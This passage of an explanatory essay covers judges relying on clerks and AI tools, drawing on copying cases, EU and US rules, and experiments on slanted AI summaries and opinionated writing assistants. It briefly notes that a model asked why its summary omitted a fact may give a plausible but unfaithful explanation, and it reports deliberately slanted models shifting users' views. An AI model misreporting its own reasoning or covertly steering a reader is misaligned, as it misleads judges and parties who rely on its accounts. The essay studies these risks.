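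In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court restored Anderson's win. The justices criticized judges who adopt the winning side's draft findings wholesale, but held that the findings are still the judge's own and that an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. Without counting how much of the text was copied, the justices found reason to think that the judge had made up his own mind: his memo came before the draft, the city had a chance to object to the draft, and the final findings differed from it considerably. Some appeals courts have remained suspicious of adopted findings. The Ninth Circuit (1996) described three other circuits as taking the judge's lack of personal attention into account, and its own approach as more critical still.

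The copying was more extreme in an English case about a father and son who owed more than €2 million on trading accounts. The judge produced the judgment by editing the Word file of the winning lawyer's closing submissions. On appeal, the losers showed that 94% of the judgment's content came from that file, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013). The judge also kept the submissions' structure, according to Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for “plagiarism” of Counsel’s closing submissions* (2013). The structure probably matters as much as the wording, since a judge who adopts one side's order of issues also adopts its framing.

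In *Crinion v IG Markets*, the Court of Appeal called it "thoroughly bad practice" for a judge to copy most of his judgment from one side's closing submissions. It narrowly upheld the judgment because it found just enough of the judge's own material to show that he had engaged with the defendants' arguments. Sir Stephen Sedley, one of the appeal judges, said that information technology had made this kind of copying "seductively easy" to do and "embarrassingly easy" to prove. A language model makes it even easier to do but much harder to prove, because the losing party never receives the model's draft and so has nothing to compare with the judgment.

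Canada's leading case on judicial copying concerned a baby who suffered brain damage at birth. After a 30-day trial, the judge found a hospital, a nurse and three doctors liable for $4 million. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) reports that 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs came almost word for word from the plaintiffs' submissions, without attribution, while 40 were in the judge's own words and seven were a mixture. British Columbia's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial.

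The Supreme Court of Canada's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013) reversed that order. Courts presume that a judge has acted with integrity, and anyone who claims otherwise needs strong evidence. Copying is a problem only if it would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the judge didn't think about the issues and decide them independently. This judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' arguments, stated the final conclusions in his own words, and awarded a different amount than they requested. The Supreme Court found that he had thought for himself, then reviewed his conclusions and upheld liability against only one of the five defendants, a doctor.

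This shows that a judgment can pass the test of independent thought and still adopt several of one side's mistaken conclusions. It doesn't prove that copying caused the errors, because judges also make mistakes when they write in their own words. But signs that a judge thought about the case are poor evidence that someone else's text didn't affect the outcome.

Appeals courts sometimes overturn copied judgments. In Ontario's *Sorger v. Bank of Nova Scotia* (1998), the appeals court found nothing to indicate that the judge had tried to consider the case independently, according to a reader's comment on Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013). ABlawg (2012) describes an Alberta case, *University of Alberta v Chang*, in which the judgments consisted of excerpts from the parties' arguments. The appeals court sent the matters back for "a proper adjudication",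 even though the excerpts came from both sides.

The other judgments stood because they contained visible evidence of thought, even when it was thin. A judge who had a model draft the reasons in the oven case could probably supply as much by rejecting one of the supplier's weaker points, adding a few paragraphs and trimming the award, and the model could write those parts too. These tests worked tolerably well when a judge had to do some thinking to produce signs of independent thought, but they are much less informative now that a model can produce them.

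### What staff may do in a judge's name

The *Morgan* and copying cases concern whether the decision-maker thought about the case. Judicial ethics committees more often ask who performed a particular task. In *Opinion 25-86*, the New York Courts committee answered a family court judge who wanted court attorneys, lawyers on the court's staff, to take over some early steps in custody, guardianship and similar cases. The judge asked about four jobs:

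- declaring that a case is ready for the court to hear
- questioning someone who wants to withdraw a petition about a family offense, and then dismissing it
- dismissing a petition when the person who filed it doesn't appear
- allowing someone to serve court papers by an alternative method

The committee refused all four. Dismissing a case because nobody came requires someone to consider why the person stayed away, even though it may look like clerical work. A person who withdraws a petition may be doing so under pressure from the family member it concerns. Even when the other side agrees that a case is ready, the judge has to make sure the agreement is genuine.

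These tasks are routine in most cases but call for judgment in a few, and staff often can't tell which kind of case they have until they look into it, which is a problem for the sorting test. A judge with supervisory or administrative authority, who presumably knew the work well, asked the question. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the federal rule that requires clerks to enter some default judgments without a judge.

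The committee is much less strict about influence. The same opinion repeats earlier advice that a law clerk may hold conferences with the parties and tell them what the clerk thinks of the case, as long as the clerk makes clear that the judge will decide independently. So a law clerk may say that the bakery should lose, but a court attorney may not dismiss the bakery's case when its lawyer fails to turn up. By analogy, a chatbot's opinion on who should win seems closer to the law clerk's opinion than to the dismissal. But the parties hear the law clerk's opinion and can respond to it, whereas they normally never see the chatbot's.

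### How much law clerks sway votes

Law clerks seem to affect how judges vote, at least on the US Supreme Court. *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) compared 66,209 votes that justices cast in cases from 1960 to 2009 with the politics of the justices' clerks, inferred from the clerks' political donations. Of the 1,599 clerks, 72% had donated at some point in their lives.

Conservative justices tend to hire conservative clerks, so the two would often agree even if the clerks had no influence. Bonica and colleagues addressed this problem by using the timing of hiring. Justices generally choose clerks well before they start; former clerks who answered a survey had accepted their jobs ten months ahead on average. Each year's clerks therefore reflect what the justice thought earlier. The researchers tested whether a justice's votes changed from one year to the next in step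 with the change in clerks. This pattern appeared only in the year when the clerks worked for the justice. If the justice's own changing views explained it, it should also have appeared before the clerks arrived and continued after they left.

The average effect was small. A justice's most liberal and most conservative groups of clerks were about two units apart on the study's scale of political views, and each unit in the conservative direction raised the justice's share of conservative votes by about 1 percentage point. Justices voted conservatively about 47% of the time, so an increase of two points means roughly 4% more conservative votes.

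The effect was much larger in more important cases and close to zero in others. The same change of clerks produced 17% more conservative votes in cases that made the front page of the *New York Times*, 22% more in cases experts rated as legally major, and 12% more in cases that closely divided the justices.

Bonica and colleagues read this pattern as evidence of persuasion, because justices who were handing decisions over to their clerks would presumably do it in minor cases that bored them, not in landmark ones. The inference is reasonable, but the data can't show what happened inside a justice's chambers, and the researchers acknowledge that clerks might also shape the information a justice sees. The estimate may be too low because many clerks' politics are unknown. In a simulation of the missing data, a true effect about twice as large would have produced the observed estimate.

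The results apply only loosely to trial courts. Supreme Court justices decide relatively few cases and have other justices to argue with. A trial judge with hundreds of files has more reason to rely on an assistant, so delegation may be more common in trial courts.

The study also mentions an episode from 1963, when the future judge Richard Posner was clerking for Justice William Brennan. Posner misunderstood the instructions and drafted an opinion for the opposite outcome to the one the justices had agreed on. Brennan and the others apparently found the draft convincing enough to change their votes. The justices had settled on an outcome before anyone wrote the draft, which is the precaution West Virginia's ethics opinion recommends for AI, and the draft changed the outcome anyway. (A model is less likely to get the instruction backward.)

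Most lawyers wouldn't call this delegated judgment. Posner made an argument, and the justices evaluated it and agreed. His argument fails the influence test, but the justices could see exactly what was persuading them. A summary that leaves out a document also influences the judge, who can't evaluate an omission she doesn't see. The law's good reasons for tolerating open persuasion don't extend very well to omissions.

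### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law has gone further than the cases on assistants by treating some influence on a decision as the decision itself. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses personal data to score how likely someone is to repay a debt, and lenders use the score. After a lender rejected a consumer's credit application because of a low score, the consumer asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and delete the data. The dispute reached an administrative court in Wiesbaden. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* explains that this court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

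The answer mattered because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. People subject to such a decision can also ask for information about the logic involved. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number, and that any harm came from the lender's independent decision.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) rejected this argument. Article 22 requires a decision that is solely automated and seriously affects the person (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that a refusal of credit was serious enough. The open question was whether a score could be a decision, given that someone else refused the loan.

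The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it to grant, carry out or end a contract. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score. It also considered the German court's report that lenders draw "strongly" on the scores and that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". In a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the CJEU warned of "a risk of circumventing" Article 22 if the score counted only as a "preparatory act", as SCHUFA argued. Only the lender would then have made a decision, although SCHUFA knew how the score worked.

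This rule is based on effect, so it applies even when a bank employee signs the refusal. It is stricter than anything in the copying cases. If a court used a tool that recommended who should win, and judges followed the recommendation almost every time, the court would struggle under the CJEU's reasoning to argue that the tool was only preparing the judges' decisions.

The CJEU didn't say how much reliance counts as "strongly." A high rate of agreement between judges and a tool doesn't prove reliance either, because judges working alone would often agree with a good tool. Identifying reliance would require knowing what the judges would have decided without the tool.

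The test is even harder to apply to summaries. A bank can count how often it refuses credit after a low score, but a summary of the oven file doesn't recommend anything, so nobody can count how often a judge follows it. Article 22 also protects only individuals, so the bakery has no rights under it if it is a company.

### Exemptions for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act treats many court tools as high-risk. Annex III lists AI systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. High-risk systems are allowed, but the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, excludes from this category systems used for "purely ancillary administrative activities" that don't affect individual cases,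 such as anonymizing judgments or helping staff communicate.

A tool that summarizes the oven file for the judge helps to research the facts, so it seems to belong on the list. But Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption is for systems intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task
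- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's completed assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- perform a task that prepares for an assessment

A system that profiles people never qualifies. Recital 53 gives indexing, searching and translating documents as examples of preparation.

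Whether a summary qualifies for the preparatory-task exemption in Article 6(3) depends on how one reads the provision. A provider could argue that summarizing qualifies simply because it comes before the judge's assessment. On a stricter reading, the task must also not materially influence the outcome, and a summary that omits the phone call might fail that test. The text gives some support to both readings. Its opening words concern influence, which favors the strict one, but the next sentence applies the exemption if "any" of the four conditions holds. The strict reading better fits the exemption's purpose and the SCHUFA case, where the CJEU refused to treat the label "preparatory" as decisive. The looser reading makes Article 6(3) a task-based rule, with the usual weakness that a task can come before the decision and still largely determine it.

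The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples to help providers and regulators apply these provisions. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, classification under the draft depends only on a system's intended purpose, and human involvement doesn't keep a system off the high-risk list. A provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk classification merely by promising that a judge will always make the final decision.

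Relying on intended purpose creates a different gap. A company that sells a general chatbot for office work doesn't intend it for judges, but a judge may use it every day to summarize evidence. A court that formally adopts the chatbot for that purpose may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The law is much less clear when a judge uses it without the court's formal adoption.

None of these duties applies to court tools yet. EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to postpone them, and the new date for Annex III systems is December 2, 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The European Commission describes its guidelines as non-binding because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

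US federal agencies have a similar test in Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact and monitor them afterward. The memo doesn't bind the courts, but the executive agencies it covers decide large numbers of benefit and immigration cases.

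"Principal basis" sounds more demanding than the CJEU's "draws strongly", because an official can draw strongly on several things but can have only a few principal reasons. If an official reads only an AI summary, the summary is arguably the principal basis for the decision, since it is the source of everything the official knows. If the official reads the summary and then the documents, the documents look like the principal basis, even if the summary determined which ones seemed important. If the decision overlooked the phone call, its stated reasons would make the contract and the late letter appear to be the principal basis. Tests of this kind are good at detecting reliance on scores and recommendations, which point to a result, but much weaker at detecting the influence of framing.

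### Whether responsibility and appeals make influence harmless

The government's losing argument from 1936 is still the best defense of rules that let judges choose how to use AI. Judges sign their decisions and answer for them, and a higher court can reverse them. On this view, it doesn't matter much what influenced the judge, because a bad influence will produce a bad decision that someone will correct.

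There is a fair amount of truth in this. Judges who know they will have to answer for a ruling have a reason to check their tools, and the parties check too. In the oven case, the bakery's lawyer would almost certainly bring up the phone call at trial, so the judge would hear about it even if the summary left it out. *Cojocaru* shows that appeals can also work. Four defendants escaped liability because the judgment, copied or not, explained its reasoning in enough detail for a higher court to find the mistakes. But this took four years and two rounds of appeals, and in a dispute over a $90,000 oven, the legal fees could easily exceed the value of the claim.

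More seriously, appeals correct clear mistakes but mostly leave close calls alone. Under *Anderson*, if the evidence supports two views of the facts, an appeals court must accept the one the trial judge chose. Suppose the summary of the oven file describes the bakery's engineer in one sentence and the supplier's engineer in four, and the judge finds that flour dust caused the fault. Both engineers are credible enough that the finding will almost certainly stand, even if a more balanced summary would have led the judge to the opposite view.

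Assistants probably also have the most influence in close cases. Bonica and colleagues found that clerks mattered in closely divided cases and hardly at all in the rest. The cases they studied mainly involved disputed law rather than disputed facts, so the parallel isn't exact, but an assistant plausibly has the most effect on a judge who could go either way. Appeals therefore do the least good in the cases where influence matters most. Responsibility is worth having because it catches gross errors, but it doesn't make an assistant's influence harmless.

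### Where an AI assistant differs from a law clerk

Courts often advise judges to treat an AI tool like a law clerk, and the comparison is useful up to a point. Both help with research and drafting but have no power to decide. In *Cojocaru*, Canada's Supreme Court accepted that appeal judges sometimes borrow paragraphs from "a helpful law clerk", according to Slaw. A judge who borrows paragraphs from a model could reasonably argue that there is no important difference.

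An AI model can influence far more cases than a law clerk can. A Supreme Court clerk usually works for one justice for one year, and in Bonica and colleagues' data the clerk's influence ended with the job, whereas a single model can serve every judge in a country. Suppose a tool's summaries change the outcome of two cases in every hundred, always in favor of suppliers. A law clerk with the same leaning who worked on 200 cases a year would change four outcomes, while a tool that courts used in 100,000 cases would change 2,000.

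Clerks with different leanings also partly offset one another. The Supreme Court clerks in the study leaned liberal on average, with an average score close to Bill Clinton's, but a justice who worries about this can hire someone who disagrees. Justice Antonin Scalia often deliberately hired liberal "counter-clerks". A judge whose court has approved only one AI tool can ask it to argue the other side, but the same tool may omit the same things both times.

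A law clerk also has personal reasons to be careful. Many clerks take an oath, and all have duties of confidentiality and a career that a bad reference could damage. New York's rules require judges to hold their staff to the standards of fidelity and diligence that bind the judges themselves. A court can stop using a model or cancel a vendor's contract, but it can't discipline the model, and the vendor's employees have probably never seen the oven file.

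It also helps that a judge can ask a law clerk why the memo left out the phone call. The clerk may remember the reason and may be embarrassed by the omission. If the judge asks a model, it will generate a plausible explanation, but the research on what models leave out suggests that this explanation may have little to do with how the model produced the summary.

A model has some advantages over a law clerk. It has no personal ties to the supplier's law firm and doesn't get tired by the ninth file of the day. It is also far easier to test. A court can run the oven file through a model a thousand times, swap the parties' names or reverse the order of the documents, and count how often the output omits the phone call. Nobody can test a law clerk this way, which is partly why Bonica and colleagues needed 50 years of votes to detect an average shift of about two percentage points.

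## Experiments on summaries and framing

Court rules allow summarizing more readily than any other task that helps a judge reach a decision. Whether it passes the influence test depends on how the summaries affect their readers. Counting a model's omissions can't show that effect, because the judge may learn the missing fact elsewhere or give it no weight.

### Law students with the full text

The experiment closest to legal work, reported in *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), found no effect on readers' judgment. In it, 206 students from nine US law schools read three complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) about race discrimination at work, a broken company agreement and unlawful debt collection.

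The researchers randomly gave each student one of four versions: the complaints alone, with AI highlighting, with a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, or with both. Both aids came from a model that Thomson Reuters already used commercially. The highlighting shaded words in blue, darker for those that had more weight in producing the summary.

The students answered multiple-choice questions about details in the text, such as the state where a company had an address for legal papers. They then rated how strongly they agreed that the plaintiff should win on the merits, and explained why. The researchers also recorded how long the students took and whether they scrolled to the end. An AI aid has no bearing on who should win, so the researchers planned to treat any shift in the merits ratings as a sign of distortion.

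They found no such shift. Neither aid detectably changed the merits ratings or the length of the explanations. Students in all four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the questions correctly. Only speed changed, with students averaging just under 16 minutes with highlighting alone and just over 22 minutes with no aid. The summary alone saved no time, and students with both aids were slower than those with only highlighting. A court that mainly wants to save time might therefore do better with highlighting, which keeps the judge reading the original words.

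These results support the English approach, under which judges read the documents as well as the summary. They are much weaker evidence about summaries that replace reading, because the whole complaint stayed on the students' screens. The researchers also used only summaries that two attorneys had both rated ready to publish, and 58 of 100 candidates met that standard. Each summary was a single sentence, which left little room for framing. One stated only that the defendant had used false information to try to collect an alleged debt, which anyone reading the complaint would learn. The complaint also gave only one side's account, so a summary of it had no opposing evidence to leave out, whereas a summary of the oven file could omit one side's evidence.

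The experiment could also have missed a small effect. About half the students saw a summary, and comparing two groups of roughly 100 people reliably detects only moderate or larger shifts in ratings.

### What models change when they summarize

Longer summaries give a model more room to change the message. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on news interviews and Amazon electronics reviews. On average, the summary's tone differed from the original's in 26% of cases. In 10% of cases, the summary reflected the start of the text noticeably more than the middle.

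The first figure mostly reflects mild changes in framing. A separate model labeled each text positive, negative or neutral, and any change of label counted, but most changes were to or from neutral. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks down the results for four of the models. For those models, labels switched between positive and negative in fewer than 1% of interviews and about 2% to 4% of reviews.

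Newer models did worse. The four models that Alessa and colleagues first tested changed the tone of 22% to 26% of the interviews, while Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which they added later, changed the tone of 46% and 42%. None of the six is close to the best models of late 2026, so the exact rates matter less than the fact that they didn't fall steadily as models improved.

The measure of early emphasis is more doubtful because it treats every part of a text as equally important. The senior reviewer who weighed the paper's peer reviews objected that if this were true of interviews, there would be no point in summarizing them. But a tendency to favor the start could matter in a court file, where the claimant's version usually comes first.

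Telling a model to be careful doesn't reliably help. Alessa and colleagues instructed Llama-3-8B to be unbiased and not to omit any of the text. The share of product reviews whose tone changed rose slightly, from 14.5% to 15.2%, and the share of summaries that overemphasized the start rose from 7% to 23%.

Asking for accuracy also backfired in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, in which Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original scientific texts. They looked for summaries that made broader claims than the originals, for example by turning a result about trial patients into a statement about patients in general, or a finding into a recommendation. One study reported that two specific doses of a diabetes drug worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary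 described the drug as effective and safe for such patients, and left out the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by Claude models didn't differ significantly from the original texts in how broadly they generalized. Across the models tested with both prompts, telling them not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. These models are now old, and current ones may behave quite differently. But the gap between models is a problem for any rule that permits "summarizing" by name, because summarizing was fairly safe with one product and unsafe with another.

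Lost qualifications matter in court because they often determine how much weight evidence deserves. Suppose the bakery's engineer wrote that the thermostat read low in three of five tests. A summary that says the engineer found a faulty thermostat is reasonable, but it omits the three-of-five result, which the supplier's lawyer would ask about first.

Models may also give extra weight to whatever a file repeats. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries overrepresent fake reviews because the summaries favor common themes and fake reviews resemble one another. Another version of the study, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, links the summaries to an average 20% improvement in sales rank for manipulated products, meaning those with low grades for review credibility. A party who makes the same point in six filings might gain a similar advantage.

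Court files also contain a lot of writing that lawyers meant to be persuasive. In *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, Alhamoud tested whether 19 techniques from advertising and communication research would change how seven models ranked products after reading articles about them. All seven were vulnerable, including GPT-5.4, which is much newer than the models in the summary studies. Ranking products such as supplements is very different from summarizing evidence, but if a slanted shopping article can sway a model, a good legal brief plausibly could too.

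### Whether readers choose differently

Alessa and colleagues tested whether slanted summaries change what readers do. They gave 70 people either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the originals.

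This is a very large effect, but the researchers deliberately chose summaries that changed the tone drastically, for example from negative to positive. Such reversals were rare in their own data. The experiment shows that a badly slanted summary can change a choice, but not how often an ordinary summary does.

Ordinary summaries seem to have a much smaller effect. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 people in the United States read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia summaries. Others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, written either without political instructions or with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. They all then gave opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers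 scored those opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57. Those who read the liberal summaries averaged 3.67, and those who read the conservative ones averaged 3.36. Wikipedia and the default summaries both described the same events accurately, but they left readers with slightly different opinions even though nobody had asked for a slant.

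The difference between Wikipedia and the default summaries is 0.14 standard deviations. An experiment needs about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, so Nielsen and colleagues would probably have missed it. Such an effect would leave most cases unchanged but could decide some close ones. It also might not carry over to a court, because a judge has to justify a finding of fact to the party who lost, whereas an opinion about strikes has no consequences for the reader.

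### Framing and anchoring in judges

Judges have more practice than shoppers or survey respondents at setting irrelevant information aside, but experiments suggest that they don't fully succeed. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich studied 167 US federal magistrate judges, who handle preliminary matters and some trials, and found that anchoring, framing and other biases influenced the judges' decisions (cited in Dominguez Braswell, *Invisible Judgments*, 2026).

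In the anchoring test, the judges read about a man who lost the use of his legs after a delivery truck hit him, and said how much they would award him. Some of them first had to rule on the company's implausible argument that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. That minimum had no legitimate bearing on the man's losses, but the judges who ruled on the argument awarded about $880,000 on average, compared with about $1.25 million among judges who never saw it.

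A later study, which Dominguez Braswell also cites, found that irrelevant numbers skewed both damages and criminal sentences. There is some evidence that judges can compensate for a bias if they know about it and want to correct it, but general awareness doesn't seem to be enough. This is a problem for court rules that rely mainly on warning judges about bias.

Descriptions of people can influence judges as well. In one experiment, 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The materials varied in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The sympathetic portrayal influenced the judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, which responded strongly to precedent but not to the sympathetic portrayal.

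Whoever summarizes a file affects how sympathetic each party looks. A model unaffected by sympathy might write a drier summary than a law clerk would, and some judges might decide better after reading it. But the summary would still influence the outcome. Although sympathy did not affect GPT-4o in one case, its summaries could still be slanted in other ways.

These experiments show that judges respond to framing and anchors in general. Because people wrote all the materials, the experiments don't show whether a model's framing is worse than a person's.

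### A judge compares staff with software

In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025), a federal trial judge in Texas, compares the work of law clerks and interns with the output of Merlin, a document-search tool that uses a language model. The comparison used a real case, a challenge to a state election law that involved about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcripts. The clerks and interns summarized portions of the testimony and timed their work.

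Merlin took seconds to summarize how curbside voting works in Texas. The staff took much longer than the hour per 25 pages typical of experienced lawyers and paralegals because, according to Rodriguez, they wanted to be exacting. Merlin's summary linked to the passages it cited, which made it a useful starting point for finding evidence. An intern's version was more focused and would have been better to include in an opinion.

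The comparison measured speed and usefulness, but Rodriguez didn't test whether either summary would have changed a ruling. Rodriguez acknowledges that the comparison was also uneven, because the intern worked from one witness on one day of the trial while Merlin could draw on the whole record.

The two summaries nonetheless give quite different impressions. The intern's includes testimony that curbside voting may take more than 45 minutes. Merlin's doesn't include a time, but it does include testimony that every polling place offers the service and that it is about as secure as voting inside. In a voting-rights case, the intern's summary makes the process look burdensome, while Merlin's makes it look routine. The difference in source material could explain all of this, in which case much of the framing happened when someone chose what to summarize.

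After publishing the real ruling, Rodriguez also asked Merlin to draft an opinion on one claim. Merlin applied the strict legal standard that the plaintiffs had proposed, as the real ruling had. Rodriguez suspects that Merlin did so only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. This is a guess about a single output, though it fits Zhai and Ching's account of how repetition affects summaries. If Rodriguez is right, a judge who agreed with the result would have had little reason to notice the effect of the extra briefs.

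### Human summaries and rival framings

Defenders of AI summaries can fairly reply that people's summaries are selective too. Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, describes how a law clerk frames the issues, builds the chronology and selects the authorities for a memo. These choices aren't visible in the finished memo, and the judge doesn't examine each one.

If people's summaries have always framed cases for judges, then summarizing involved judgment long before anyone used AI for it. That is a good reason not to hold AI to a standard that no law clerk could meet, but it doesn't support rules that class summarizing as clerical.

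People also do better than models in some respects. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries experts wrote for a medical publication. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. But the experts were writing for other experts, and an overworked law clerk might be less careful.

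Dominguez Braswell thinks AI could make framing easier to see. Before offering any analysis, a tool would prompt the judge to frame the issue. It would then show the judge's version beside the parties' versions. A judge whose version matched one party's brief almost word for word could consider whether that framing was right or the result of anchoring. The tool could also save the judge's first inclination for comparison with the final analysis, and flag facts the judge assumed without support in the record.

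In a simpler variant, a model would summarize the file twice, once for each side. Cho and colleagues found that changing the intended reader changed how favorable a summary seemed, so models can evidently produce rival versions. In the oven case, a summary written for the bakery would almost certainly mention the phone call. A judge who read both summaries would see what the supplier's version had left out.

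This is probably the most promising remedy for omissions, but a fact that helps neither side, such as a doubt about the court's jurisdiction, might appear in neither summary. The parties' briefs already offer rival framings, so the benefit would be greatest where one party has no lawyer. The method also can't be called clerical, because making the best case for each side is advocates' work. Quebec's guidelines would presumably forbid it, because it requires the model to choose which facts matter.

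Dominguez Braswell's own proposal is untested. The article warns that a badly designed prompt could reinforce a judge's first instinct instead of testing it, or give the judge a false sense of having overcome a bias. A record of a judge's early leanings would also need strong protection. Unlike the proposal, most current tools combine the framing and the chronology into one polished answer.

### Judges with the full file and opposing lawyers

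None of these experiments gave judges a real file, opposing lawyers and an AI summary. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that experiments comparing people with algorithms simplify the information real judges face. Studies of actual courts are more realistic, but they make it harder to tell what would have happened without the tool.

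Laboratory experiments could easily overstate these effects. In the oven case, two sets of briefs, live witnesses and the bakery's lawyer could counter a misleading summary. The shoppers and survey respondents had no comparable sources of information.

These estimates could also be too small. The students in Nielsen and colleagues' experiment took as long as they needed, while many judges work under heavy caseloads. The students also used the tool in a single session, whereas a judge who has found the first 50 summaries reliable may check the next one less closely.

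Risk scores predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. This gives some reason to expect modest effects from summaries too. But judges can compare a score with their own view of the defendant and reject it. Because a summary helps form that view, judges may be less likely to resist it.

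A direct test would give comparable judges the same file, briefs and oral argument, vary only the summary, and compare the rulings. Field trials of whole AI systems can't easily replace this test. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial that randomized access to an AI assistant among 1,559 judges in Pakistan, but that access covers much more than summaries. The English judiciary could add the direct test to its pilots, using closed or mock cases so that no real party is put at risk.

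## Experiments on drafts and recommendations

A judge can see and reject the conclusion in a draft judgment or a recommendation. Court rules rely heavily on this power, because they treat a judge who reads, edits and signs a draft as the person who decided. Much of the evidence on how people use that power comes from experiments in which members of the public wrote with AI, and from a trial of risk scores in a Wisconsin court.

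### Writing with a model that takes sides

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a slanted assistant changes what people write and think. In the experiment, 1,506 people in the United States were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, built on the early OpenAI model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. A hidden instruction told the model to explain why social media is good or, for another group, why it is bad. The writers could accept its words one at a time or ignore them.

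Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue the side its suggestions supported. They composed 63% of their sentences alone and took only 11.5% entirely from the model, so they hadn't simply let it write for them. Haste explains part of the effect, but among people who spent four to six minutes on a post of about five sentences, the shift was still roughly half as large as among the fastest writers.

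The writers' own opinions moved too, though less. In a survey afterward, 45% of those who had worked with the favorable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Few noticed the slant, and even among people whose view the model contradicted, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how AI suggestions influence writing. They replayed writing sessions to 19 participants and asked what they had been thinking at each point, then analyzed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had finished working out their own ideas, so the writers began judging the model's ideas instead. Topics the model raised were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt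 in full control because they could always edit the result.

A larger study from the same line of research, published in March 2026, covered more contested subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the study's two experiments had over 2,500 participants. Those who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point toward the model's position on a five-point scale, and even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that people's attitudes still shifted when the team warned them about the bias, whether before or after they wrote.

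This adds to the doubts about court rules that rely on warnings. It is less clear how much of the effect would carry over to judges, because the researchers deliberately slanted the models, and Jakesch and colleagues chose a subject on which few people have firm views. Judges also hear both sides and must justify the result.

But the slant is less artificial than it seems. Jakesch and colleagues produced it by telling the model to explain why one answer was right. A judge who leans toward the supplier in the oven case and asks for draft reasons in the supplier's favor gives much the same instruction. The draft will be one-sided, and working through it may make the judge's tentative view firmer.

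### Editing a draft after forming a view

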